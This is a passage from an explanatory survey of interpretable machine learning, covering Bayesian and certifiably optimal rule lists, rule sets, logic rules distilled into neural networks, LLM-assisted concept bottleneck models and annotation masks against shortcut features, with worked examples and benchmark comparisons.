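Now suppose an antecedent applies to ten of the patients, nine of whom had a stroke, and only one of the other ten had a stroke. Each group has a marginal likelihood of 9! · 1!/11! = 1/110, and their product is 1/12,100. The data therefore favour the split by 3,879,876/12,100, or about 321 to 1. The rule enters the list if the prior penalises it by a factor smaller than this ratio.

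This depends on the kind of rule. In an example with μ = 3, κ = 1 and at most two conditions per antecedent, mining has left 100 antecedents with one condition and 2,000 with two. The prior probability is 2/3 that a rule has one condition and 1/3 that it has two.

| Antecedent | Prior factor for adding the rule | Posterior odds for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 3 · 2/3 · 1/100 = 1/50 | 6.4 to 1 in favour |
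| Two conditions | 3 · 1/3 · 1/2,000 = 1/2,000 | 6.2 to 1 against |

The same evidence is enough to add the simple rule to the list but not the more complicated one. With twice as many patients in the same proportions, the data would favour the split by about 355,000 to 1, and both rules would easily enter the list. The prior therefore restrains the list most when data are scarce. With thousands of patients, a list can grow well past μ if the data contain enough real distinctions.

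### Searching by adding, removing and moving rules

To explore the possible lists, Letham and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders through the lists and spends more time on those with a high posterior probability. It starts from a list drawn from the prior and repeatedly proposes one of three changes, each with equal probability:

- add an unused antecedent at a random position,
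- remove a rule,
- move a rule to a different position.

Moving a rule matters because it changes which patients the rules below it capture. The algorithm accepts a proposed list d* in place of the current list d with probability

min(1, [p(d* | data) / p(d | data)] · [Q(d | d*) / Q(d* | d)])

where Q(d* | d) is the probability of proposing d* from d. The second ratio corrects for the fact that some changes are easier to propose than to undo. With 2,200 candidates, for instance, there are 13,170 ways to add a rule to a list of five, but only six ways to remove one from the resulting list.

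The algorithm sometimes accepts a less probable list, which lets it leave a list that no single change can improve. Standard decision-tree algorithms are greedy in that they choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back to the first, although pruning may later remove branches. A bad choice near the top can therefore make the tree less accurate and larger than necessary.

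The result is a large sample of lists, but a doctor needs only one. To choose it, Letham and colleagues compute the average number of rules and of conditions per rule in the sample, then take the most probable list close to both averages. They don't use the MAP model, the most probable list overall, because it may be much shorter than a typical list. There are so many long lists that each has a very low prior probability.

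The alternative is to average the predictions of all the sampled lists, but nobody can follow such an average by hand. Letham and colleagues suggest showing a few of the lists as example explanations. This brings back the problem of fidelity, since a displayed list may give a different risk from the average.

### Predicting strokes

The stroke study was about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often estimate that risk with a score called CHADS₂. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot. Experts designed the score by hand, and the study that introduced it used 1,733 patients.

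Letham and colleagues used insurance records from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They took the 12,586 patients who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records on either side of it. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within the year after the diagnosis. The features were age, sex, and whether each drug or condition appeared in the earlier records. With μ = 3 and κ = 1, one of the five training runs produced this list:

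| Rule | Stroke risk within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| If paralysis of one side of the body and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Otherwise, if cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Otherwise, if an earlier mini-stroke | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Otherwise, if a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Otherwise, if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
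| Otherwise, if aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Otherwise | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The list has six rules, twice the prior mean, and a default. It is easy to use, but a rule is misleading when read without the ones above it. The 4.6% risk applies only to patients aged 70 or under who meet none of the conditions higher in the list. A 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke gets 23.8%.

The next table gives the AUC on patients not used in training. CHA₂DS₂-VASc is an extended version of CHADS₂, and CART and C5.0 are standard decision-tree algorithms. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, and a support vector machine can separate the classes with a curved boundary.

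| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Average over sampled lists | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.539 |
| Logistic regression with L1 penalty | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
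| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |

The single list beat both medical scores and both kinds of decision tree, but it was 0.018 behind the random forest. Averaging over the lists closed that gap, so using one readable list instead lowered performance by about 0.02 on these data.

The comparison with CHADS₂ somewhat favours the rule list, because the list was trained on the same Medicaid database that supplied the test patients, while CHADS₂ came from a different group. Among the 4,218 men, the list's advantage was only 0.008, well within the variation between test groups.

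Logistic regression with an L1 penalty is a stronger alternative. It had a slightly higher AUC than the single list and trained in about three seconds, compared with 21 minutes for the list. Of the other learning methods, Letham and colleagues count only decision trees as interpretable, but a linear model with few nonzero coefficients is readable too. It can also add up several moderate risks, whereas a decision list uses only the first matching rule. A patient matched by the rule for an earlier mini-stroke therefore gets the same 23.8% predicted stroke risk with or without diabetes and heart failure. The study did not include a neural network, so it does not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a rule list over one.

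### Different lists from similar data

The five training runs in the stroke study gave lists that shared many antecedents but were not identical. Letham and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer: telling from the final board of a game of noughts and crosses whether the X player won. Eight rules are enough, one for each way to get three X's in a row. The method found all eight in every run, while C5.0 was right 94% of the time and CART 90%. However, they had set the prior to expect eight rules with three conditions each, which matches the correct answer.

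*Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) repeated the tic-tac-toe task with a faster algorithm. On one part of the data, the algorithm found the eight ways for X to win. On another, it found the eight ways for O to win, followed by a default prediction that X probably won, and this list was wrong only about some drawn games. On a third part, it mixed rules about X with rules about O. All three lists were almost perfectly accurate, but a reader would learn something different from each about how the game works.

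Letham and colleagues see an advantage in having many good lists, because users can choose among them. They recommend averaging over the lists for anyone who needs stability. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) aims to find the collection of good lists rather than a single best one.

### Falling rule lists

In the stroke list, the risk rises from 4.6% to 8.7% between the last two lines, so a doctor looking for the patients at highest risk cannot assume that everyone lower on the list is safer. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2014) requires that the risk never increase from one line to the next.

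The prior ensures that risk never increases down the list. It describes each risk through its odds, the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. The default rule, at the bottom, has odds K, and each line above it has the odds of the line below multiplied by a factor of at least 1. For example, if K is 0.1 and the factors are 2 and then 3, the odds from bottom to top are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which correspond to risks of 9%, 17% and 38%. Since the prior gives no probability to factors below 1, the algorithm can't produce a list in which a line has a higher risk than the one above it.

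Wang and Rudin used the method to predict which of about 8,000 hospital patients would return within 30 days. The first line of the list covers patients with bed sores who had missed appointments, and they have a 33% risk of readmission. The default, at the bottom, covers 3,031 patients with a risk of 0.9%. The top three lines contain 17% of the patients and about 56% of the readmissions, going by the counts in the list. A hospital with few places on a follow-up programme could fill them using only those three lines.

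The extra constraint did not reduce accuracy much on these data. The AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for a random forest and 0.82 for logistic regression. On four public datasets, the falling lists scored 0.03 to 0.06 below the best method. Wang and Rudin say they expected some loss from such a strong restriction, and that whether the clearer order justifies it depends on the application. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) replaces the Bayesian model with direct optimisation and adds "softly" falling lists, which relax the constraint.

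### Bayesian rule sets

Another way to make rules easier to read is to remove their order. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) learns a set of rules that all predict the same outcome. The model predicts that outcome if at least one rule applies, and the opposite outcome if none does.

They developed the method to predict which drivers would accept a coupon offered through their car's screen. One model predicts that a driver will accept a coffee house coupon if either of two rules is met. Both rules require that the driver visits coffee houses at least once a month. The first also requires that the driver isn't heading anywhere urgent and has no children in the car, while the second requires that the coupon expires in a day. Each rule holds regardless of the other, so a reader can check it alone, which isn't possible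 with the lower lines of a decision list.

The drawback is that the rule set's predictions are coarser. A decision list has a separate risk for each rule, while the rule set has only two rates, one for cases that match at least one rule and one for cases that match none. If two patients with stroke risks of 58.9% and 23.8% both matched a rule, the rule set would give them the same predicted risk.

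Wang and colleagues offer two priors. One draws the number of rules and their lengths from Poisson distributions, much like the prior for lists. The other sorts candidate rules into pools by length and gives each pool its own selection probability, so the designer can make long rules rarer. Wang and colleagues report that when accuracy suffers, it is usually because the data don't fit the form of a rule set, not because the search failed to find the best rule set.

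### Making the search faster

Yang and colleagues keep the model of Letham and colleagues but change the computation. Most of the computing time goes into finding which rule captures which case. Their algorithm stores each antecedent as a string of bits, with a 1 for every case it applies to. Suppose the first antecedent is 1100 and the second is 0110 for four patients. The second rule captures the patients with a 1 in its own string and a 0 in the first rule's, which gives 0010. A processor can perform this operation on many bits at once. When the algorithm changes one rule, it also reuses the results for all the rules above it. These changes and a faster programming language made the code over 100 times faster.

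The algorithm can also reject some lists without completing them. For any opening sequence of rules, it calculates the highest posterior a list with that opening could have, by assuming that the later rules separate the remaining cases perfectly. If that maximum is lower than the posterior of a list it has already found, no list with that opening can be the best. In noughts and crosses, the best list found had a log posterior of −105. A list that opened with two uninformative rules, one of which only checked for an O in the bottom middle square, could reach at most −273.

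On census data for 45,121 people, the algorithm took 18 seconds to learn to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its AUC was higher than that of CART or C4.5, an earlier version of C5.0. But one of the lists it learned had 18 rules before the default. A person reaches the default only after failing all 18 checks, which is well above the average path of ten that Wu and colleagues thought people could manage. Yang and colleagues had set the prior's expected length for each dataset to match the list from a preliminary run, so the prior reflected the data rather than how long a list people could follow.

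Larger problems are feasible but slow. With a million cases and about 1,000 candidate rules, the algorithm took 45 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for CART. With 50,000 cases and 50,000 candidate rules, it took two and a half hours, compared with 84 seconds for CART.

### CORELS and the certificate of optimality

A random search can return an excellent list without anyone knowing whether a better one exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, replace it with an algorithm called CORELS, which proves that its list is the best possible. It minimises

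(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

which is the penalised objective from the beginning, with the number of rules as the interpretability penalty. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

The proof relies on the fact that once the opening rules have captured a case and misclassified it, no later rule can correct the mistake. The errors of the opening rules plus their penalty are therefore a lower bound on the objective for every list that begins with them. Suppose λ is 0.02 and the best list so far has an objective of 0.20. If three opening rules misclassify 15% of the cases, every list that starts with them has an objective of at least 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21, and CORELS discards them all. If the three rules misclassify 13%, the bound is 0.19. A list that ends after those three rules might still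 score below 0.20, but a fourth rule would raise the bound to 0.21, so CORELS doesn't need to examine any longer list that starts with them.

Other bounds shorten the search further:

- The best list has at most 1/(2λ) rules, because a list with no rules is wrong at most half the time. With λ = 0.01, the limit is 50.
- Each rule in the best list must capture at least a share λ of the cases. Removing a rule saves λ and can't add more errors than the number of cases it captured.
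- If the same opening rules appear in several orders, CORELS only has to continue with the most accurate order.

CORELS certifies its best list as optimal once it has examined or excluded every other list. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

The best-known result concerns the court data behind the dispute over COMPAS. The CORELS list predicts that a person will reoffend within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues report that such lists are about as accurate as COMPAS. But the list is not a guide to policy. They warn that it is not a causal model and does not account for the different harms of wrongly predicting a crime and failing to predict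 one.

The certificate holds only for the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate antecedents. It does not guarantee that the list is the most accurate for new cases, or that no better model exists outside the class.

The CORELS objective is also less suited to rare outcomes. CORELS predicts the more common outcome at each rule, without probabilities. In the stroke list, only the first line has a risk above 50%, so CORELS would predict "no stroke" on all the others. It could delete five of the six rules without changing any predictions, although those rules separate patients with a 48% risk from patients with a 5% risk. For rare outcomes, where doctors need to rank people by risk, a Bayesian rule list is more useful even without a proof that it is optimal. Angelino and colleagues mention that the two kinds of error could be weighted differently, but they leave this out.

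### Categories, candidates and raw data

All these methods need conditions that are either true or false, so someone has to divide continuous features into categories first. Letham and colleagues cut age at 50, 60, 70 and 80. As a result, the stroke list's risk estimate for a healthy patient nearly doubles, from 4.6% to 8.7%, when the patient's age passes 70. More cut points would make the steps smaller but lengthen the search by adding candidates. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) reduces the problem by allowing a single condition to include several values of a feature, so that one rule replaces several narrow ones.

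Mining limits what the list can express. The list can't include a rare disease that almost always leads to a stroke if the disease's support is below the minimum, or a pattern of three conditions if the limit is two. CORELS avoids the first problem as long as the minimum support is no higher than λ, since its best list doesn't need rules with support below λ, but the limit on conditions remains. Mining can also take a lot of computation, and *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) criticises the approach because collecting all the candidates in advance takes much more than learning rules greedily.

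Recent research has worked on each of these limits. In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina (2024) states that exact methods remain impractical for large datasets. His algorithm searches on a random sample of the cases and is up to 100 times faster than exact methods. It offers a mathematical guarantee that the resulting list is close to the best one, but not a proof that it is the best.

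Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* that leading algorithms for rule sets favour accuracy, and that the rules often cover too few cases or are too numerous. They report average coverage more than 2.5 times that of the next best algorithm, with higher accuracy. Another line of research drops the separate stages. *Neural rule lists*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Walter and Vreeken cited in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), aims to learn the cut points, the rules and their order together. If this works reliably, nobody will have to choose the categories in advance, although a cut at age 67.3 may make less sense to a doctor than one at 70.

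Rule lists are still unsuitable for raw images or text. As with decision trees, conditions on single pixels would mean little to a person, and no short list of them would recognise an object that can appear anywhere in a photograph. Rule lists can work with features that someone has already extracted. Letham and colleagues cite a project that used rule lists to screen for Alzheimer's disease from measurements of the pen strokes in clock drawings, and another that classified documents by keywords. Where nobody can name the useful features in advance, a network still has to learn them, and any rules have to be introduced through its training.

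## Building rules into neural network training

People often know a useful rule for a task even when they can't write rules that cover all of it. Nobody can list every way to praise a film, for example. In a sentence such as "the plot is thin, but the acting is superb", though, the part after "but" usually decides whether the review is positive. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) train a network on labelled sentences and this rule at the same time.

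### A teacher that applies the rule

At each training step, the algorithm builds a second predictor, the teacher, by correcting the network's own probabilities. If the network gives output y the probability p(y | x), the teacher gives it

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−Σ_l w_l · (1 − r_l(x, y)))

where w_l is the weight of rule l, and r_l(x, y) is 1 if the output satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Suppose the network gives a class a probability of 0.6, and that class breaks a rule of weight 2. The exponential reduces 0.6 to 0.6 · e⁻² = 0.08, while the other class keeps its 0.4. Rescaling the two numbers so that they add up to 1 gives 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. With an infinite weight, the probability would fall to zero.

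The formula is the exact solution to a penalised objective. The teacher is the q that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) + Σ_l w_l · (1 − average truth of rule l under q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the network's. The penalty here acts on predictions, whereas the penalties in the earlier sections acted on the model's weights, slopes or size.

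A rule can also be partly true. The truth value of the "but" rule depends on the network's prediction for the words after "but". If the network gives those words a 0.9 probability of being positive, the rule has a truth value of 0.95 for calling the whole sentence positive and 0.55 for calling it negative. With the rule weight of 6 that Hu and colleagues use, the teacher would then raise the network's probability that the whole sentence is positive from, for example, 0.3 to 0.83.

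The network, called the student, then takes a gradient step to reduce

(1 − π) · (loss against the true label) + π · (loss against the teacher's probabilities)

Training a network to imitate another model's probabilities is called distillation. The share π given to imitation starts near zero, because the first teachers are corrected copies of an untrained network, and passes one half by the 14th epoch. After training, a user can run the student alone or use the teacher, which is the student with its output corrected once more.

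### Whether the rule reaches the weights

Distillation is meant to transfer the rule into the student's weights, so that the student follows it on its own. On a standard set of film-review sentences, Hu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.2% for the ordinary network, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher, so most of the gain seemed to come from distillation.

*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the experiment with the original code and 100 random starting points, since results on such a small dataset can vary from run to run. The accuracy of the ordinary network, trained on whole sentences only, ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending on the starting point. This 3.7-point spread is larger than any of the reported gains.

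| Model | Accuracy reported by Hu and colleagues | Average of 100 runs | Average on "but" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Student | 88.8% | 88.0% | 82.2% |
| Ordinary network, rule applied when predicting | 87.9% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Student, rule applied when predicting (teacher) | 89.3% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

The student network learned little of the rule through distillation, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points, or about six of the 1,821 test sentences. Applying the rule to a finished network raised accuracy by 1.1 points overall and by 9.3 points on the "but" sentences.

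Results in the original paper support the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues also trained a network to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They added rules of infinite weight against impossible sequences, such as a person's name that begins in the middle of an organisation's name. They measured performance by F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most of the names and is usually right about those it marks. F1 rose from 89.6 to 89.8 for the student and to 91.1 for the teacher, so nearly all of the gain required applying the rules at prediction time.

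A network with better word representations may not need the rule. Krishna and colleagues replaced the network's word representations with those of ELMo, a language model trained on a large amount of text. Without the rule, accuracy on the "but" sentences rose from 78.7% to 86.5%, and adding the rule to the new model made no significant difference. They also asked nine people to rate each "but" sentence. On the sentences with the clearest ratings, applying the rule made the models slightly worse.

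Hand-written rules may still be worth adding when labels are scarce. Hu and colleagues reported that the teacher beat the ordinary network by 2.6 points with 5% of the labelled sentences and by 2.0 points with 30%. But that 0.6-point difference is small compared with the variation Krishna and colleagues found between networks with different initial weights.

None of this makes the network readable. The student is an ordinary network with the same number of weights as before, and a reader can't find the rule in them. With the teacher, a reader can see one step of the calculation, the correction for "but". However, that correction depends on the network's judgement of the words after "but", which is still opaque. Giving the rule an infinite weight guarantees that the teacher never breaks it, but doesn't explain the prediction.

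### Learning a rule list by gradient descent

Gradient descent can also learn the rules themselves, so that the final model is a list of rules with no neural network. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) does this with a method called NeuRules. Decision lists are hard to train this way because they change in jumps. A patient's age is either inside a range or outside it, a rule either applies or doesn't, and one rule comes before another. NeuRules makes all three smooth at the start of training and sharpens them later.

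A condition has the form a < x < b, where x is a feature and training adjusts the thresholds a and b. Its smooth truth value is

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

where t is a temperature. Suppose the condition is 0.3 < x < 0.7 and a case has x = 0.2. The truth value is 0.37 at the starting temperature of 0.2 and 0.12 at the final temperature of 0.05, while a strict condition would give 0. As long as the value is well above zero, its slope indicates how much lowering a would help to bring the case into the range. Every rule has its own thresholds, so two rules can divide age at different points.

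To join conditions with "and", NeuRules takes a weighted harmonic mean of their truth values:

Σ_j v_j / Σ_j (v_j / truth_j)

For two conditions of equal weight with truth values of 1 and 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55. One false condition reduces the result to zero, as "and" requires, and a condition with a weight v_j of zero drops out of the rule. But the slopes also become zero when a condition is false, so training can't remove a condition that is wrongly blocking the rule. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small number to the truth values, which keeps the slopes above zero. If a rule should apply to a case, training can then reduce the weights of the conditions that the case fails. Without this change, the average F1 fell by more than 0.3.

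Training learns a priority for each rule, which determines the order of the rules. In a strict list, the applicable rule with the highest priority makes the prediction. During training, all the rules contribute, and their shares depend on their priorities, a second temperature and some random noise, which helps the algorithm try different orders. Without the noise, two applicable rules with priorities of 2 and 1 have shares of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first rule's share is over 99.99%.

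Both temperatures fall during the second half of training. The algorithm then fixes the thresholds, keeps the conditions whose weights are above zero and sorts the rules by priority. The result is an ordinary decision list that makes the predictions itself, so there is no need to measure its fidelity to another model. In a list learned from heart disease data, the third rule predicts "no" if the patient's resting blood pressure is below 151, ST depression (an ECG measure) is below 2.65 and the result for thalassaemia, a blood disorder, is normal.

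The training objective penalises rules that decide too few or too many cases, but it does not penalise complexity. The user sets the number of rules, and only the way the conditions combine encourages short rules.

### Comparison with exact and sampled rule lists

Xu and colleagues tested NeuRules on 22 two-class datasets of 155 to about 45,000 cases, allowing ten rules per list. They compared it with CORELS, the exact search of Angelino and colleagues, and with the sampled Bayesian lists of Yang and colleagues. They also compared it with RL-Net, an earlier neural rule list with a fixed order, and CLASSY, which adds rules greedily according to how well they compress the data.

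| Method | Average F1 | Average accuracy | Conditions per rule, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 0.79 | 0.80 | 4 (7.9) |
| RL-Net | 0.77 | 0.79 | 6 (9.7) |
| CLASSY | 0.76 | 0.78 | 3 (2.9) |
| Sampled Bayesian lists | 0.73 | 0.75 | 2 (1.9) |
| CORELS | 0.63 | 0.68 | 2 (1.8) |

NeuRules did better than the Bayesian lists on average, but not consistently. Of the 18 datasets where sampling finished within the 24-hour limit, NeuRules had a higher F1 on eight, the Bayesian lists had a higher F1 on six, and they tied on four. About half of the total difference comes from one dataset on phishing websites, where the Bayesian list did no better than always giving the more common answer. The benefit of learned thresholds is clearest on the Ring dataset, which has only continuous features. NeuRules scored 0.92 there, and the Bayesian lists scored 0.83.

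The CORELS results are harder to trust. On one malware dataset, CORELS classified about 20% of cases correctly, while always predicting the more common class would be correct about 80% of the time. An optimal list could hardly do so badly, because the candidates include the empty list, which always predicts the more common class and would have a far better objective. Xu and colleagues limited the search to 10,000 iterations, so it may have stopped before finding the optimal list. CORELS also failed to finish on at least six datasets. The comparison shows that exact search is difficult to use on such data, but it doesn't show how accurate the optimal lists would be.

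*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, which proposes a rival method called FLARE, reports less favourable results. It tested rule learners on 42 datasets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. NeuRules and CORELS both scored about 65.8, CLASSY 68.6, an ordinary decision tree 73.5 and a random forest 77.8. Researchers who propose a method may not get the best out of its rivals, but the same caution applies to the tests by Xu and colleagues. The advantage of learning a strict list by gradient descent is therefore not yet established.

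FLARE replaces the strict decision list with a points system. Each rule adds points for or against each class, and the class with the most points wins. The paper reports that 100 random rules with learned points predicted better than the published differentiable rule learners it tested. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing many rules together, which a decision list can't do. The full version scored 77.7, level with the random forest, but it averages eight models of 120 rules each. A smaller version scored 74.0 with an average of 33 rules and 1.4 conditions per rule.

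Both methods produce a predictor that a person can read, but reading it may take a lot of work. A NeuRules list of ten rules with eight conditions each has 80 conditions. The rules in the small version of FLARE are much shorter, but to make a prediction by hand, a person has to add up the points from all 33, including rules that apply only partly. Neither paper reports a test of whether people could do this.

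### Concepts proposed by a language model

Rules with conditions on age or blood pressure need tabular data, but much of what doctors know about a patient is only in written notes. A concept bottleneck model handles such notes in two stages. A complex model first answers a short list of questions about each case, such as "Does the note mention a history of drug use?". A simple model then makes the prediction from those answers alone. Researchers traditionally choose these questions, called concepts, before training, which risks leaving out an important one.

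Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, search for the concepts during training with the help of a large language model. Their method, BC-LLM, uses logistic regression as the second stage:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁c₁(x) + … + θ_K c_K(x))

where c_k(x) is the answer to question k, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The number of concepts K is typically between 4 and 10.

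Before the search, the language model writes short key phrases for every case, such as "chronic kidney disease". The algorithm then replaces one concept at a time:

1. It removes a concept and splits the training cases at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, it finds the key phrases that best predict the outcome given the remaining concepts.
3. The language model sees these phrases and proposes new questions, such as whether the patient has a history of kidney disease.
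4. The language model answers the new questions for every case.
5. The algorithm uses the second part of the data to decide whether to accept a new concept.

With a single candidate, the probability of acceptance is

min(1, p(second part | first part, new concepts) / p(second part | first part, old concepts))

The algorithm always accepts the new set if it makes the outcomes in the second part more probable, and accepts it half the time if it makes them half as probable. This is the same kind of random search that Letham and colleagues use for rule lists, except that the candidates come from a language model instead of a fixed pool.

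The split lets the search correct the language model's mistakes. If the model proposed questions without seeing any data, most would be irrelevant, and the search would be slow. If it saw all the data and its proposals counted as draws from the posterior, the acceptance probability would always be 1, and the search could never reject a bad question. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges to the best concepts as the amount of data grows, even if the language model's proposals are inconsistent.

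The algorithm tracks uncertainty by storing the set of concepts after every step instead of choosing a single set. The share of stored sets that contain a concept estimates that concept's posterior probability, and the algorithm averages its predictions over all the sets. In a model of hospital readmission, "history of drug use" was in 76% of the sets and "substance dependence" in 6%. These estimates are rough because Feng and colleagues make only five passes through the concepts. All the published shares for this model are consistent with just 17 stored sets.

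### How well the concepts work

The task with bird photographs was to tell apart species of the same family, and the language model wasn't told that the labels were species. Across 37 families, Feng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68.0% for BC-LLM, 65.8% for a model whose concepts people chose and labelled, and 66.4% for ResNet, an image network. The intervals overlap widely, and the team retrained only the last layer of ResNet. For species missing from the training data, BC-LLM's predictions were less certain than those of the other concept models, as they should be, but ResNet's were even less certain.

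One test of BC-LLM paired real hospital notes with outcomes simulated from five facts, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired, so the correct concepts were known. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five correct concepts from the start. Several versions of the smoking question remained plausible under BC-LLM, which is reasonable because the data could hardly distinguish them.

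The most practical test concerned patients with heart failure. A hospital's existing model predicted readmission from laboratory results and other tabular data with an AUC of 0.60. Adding four concepts from the notes of 1,000 patients raised the AUC to 0.64 on 500 others, but the improvement is uncertain because the 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with at most 2.1 for the features of the other models. They pointed out that some concepts suggested actions, such as making sure that a patient has follow-up appointments. Others were vague, such as "complex medical history". The ratings also don't measure whether the clinicians could predict what the model would do.

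A doctor can follow the second stage of a single BC-LLM model by multiplying four answers by four coefficients. Nobody can follow the first stage, a language model, but the doctor can easily check its answers against the note, for example by looking for a mention of drug use. This works only if each answer reflects just the concept in its question. Feng and colleagues warn that some concept models return graded scores, such as 0.2 for "grey breast" when the bird's breast is blue, and so pass on information beyond that concept. They let the language model give a probability when it is unsure, but never train it together with the second stage, because it could then learn to exploit this extra information.

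The averaged version is harder to read because each prediction depends on many sets of concepts. Showing only the most common set raises the same fidelity problem as with averaged rule lists.

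## Marking the inputs a model should ignore

An expert who can't write a rule for a task can often still identify features that a model should ignore. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites networks that relied on hospital tags to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and on bandages to diagnose skin cancer. Such features, called shortcuts, predict the right answer in the training data but not in other hospitals. If a radiologist marks the tag on each X-ray, training can discourage the network from using those pixels.

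### The annotation mask

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez collect such marks in an annotation mask A, a table with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. The entry A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to the prediction for example n, and 0 otherwise. The network minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

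where yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term, "right answers", is the usual logarithmic loss. The second, "right reasons", penalises the squared input gradients wherever the mask is 1. The third is a weak penalty on squared weights.

Suppose the slopes for a patient's age, hospital code and blood pressure are 0.5, −2 and 0.3. If an expert marks only the hospital code, the mask is (0, 1, 0) and the second term is 4λ. The slopes for age and blood pressure are not penalised. The expert doesn't have to annotate every case, because a mask of all zeros turns the penalty off for an example. A mask of all ones penalises every slope, much as double backpropagation does.

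The expert could instead mark the relevant features, and training could try to make their slopes large. Ross and colleagues decided against this because relevant features often should have small slopes. If an image is clearly a 7, making one pixel slightly brighter should hardly change the answer. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's slope should be, whereas an irrelevant feature's slope should be zero.

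Penalising the marked features is more complicated than deleting them, but it allows for annotation mistakes because the network can still use a wrongly marked feature if it is useful enough. The mask has a separate row for each example because a pixel that is part of the background in one image may be part of the object in another.

Setting the penalty strength λ is harder than usual because, if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it scores better in cross-validation. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the first two terms are about the same size at the start of training. In their test, this also gave the highest accuracy on data without the shortcut, and a tenfold error in λ made little difference. When λ was much too large, the first term became negligible and the network did no better than guessing. They used λ = 1,000 in most experiments.

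### Decoy MNIST and other planted shortcuts

The best-known test, Decoy MNIST, adds a shortcut to the standard handwritten digits. Each image has a grey square, four pixels wide, in a random corner. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so it is 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the brightness is random.

On the ordinary digits, a network with two hidden layers classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. In one case, it mistook a 7 for a 3 because of the square. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares in the mask, test accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary digits.

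A second test used tabular data. The team joined each of 100 tumour records to the measurements of an iris flower, so that one species always came with one diagnosis. The network was right 92% of the time on new records of this kind, but only 81% without the four flower measurements. When those measurements were marked as inputs to ignore, the network's accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

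The third test shows how many annotations the method needs. It used images of five by five pixels, in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough for perfect accuracy, but the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners made it switch to the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, when they were scattered randomly across training batches. When every batch included annotated images, 50 (0.2%) were enough. At intermediate values of λ or amounts of annotation, the network used a mixture of both rules.

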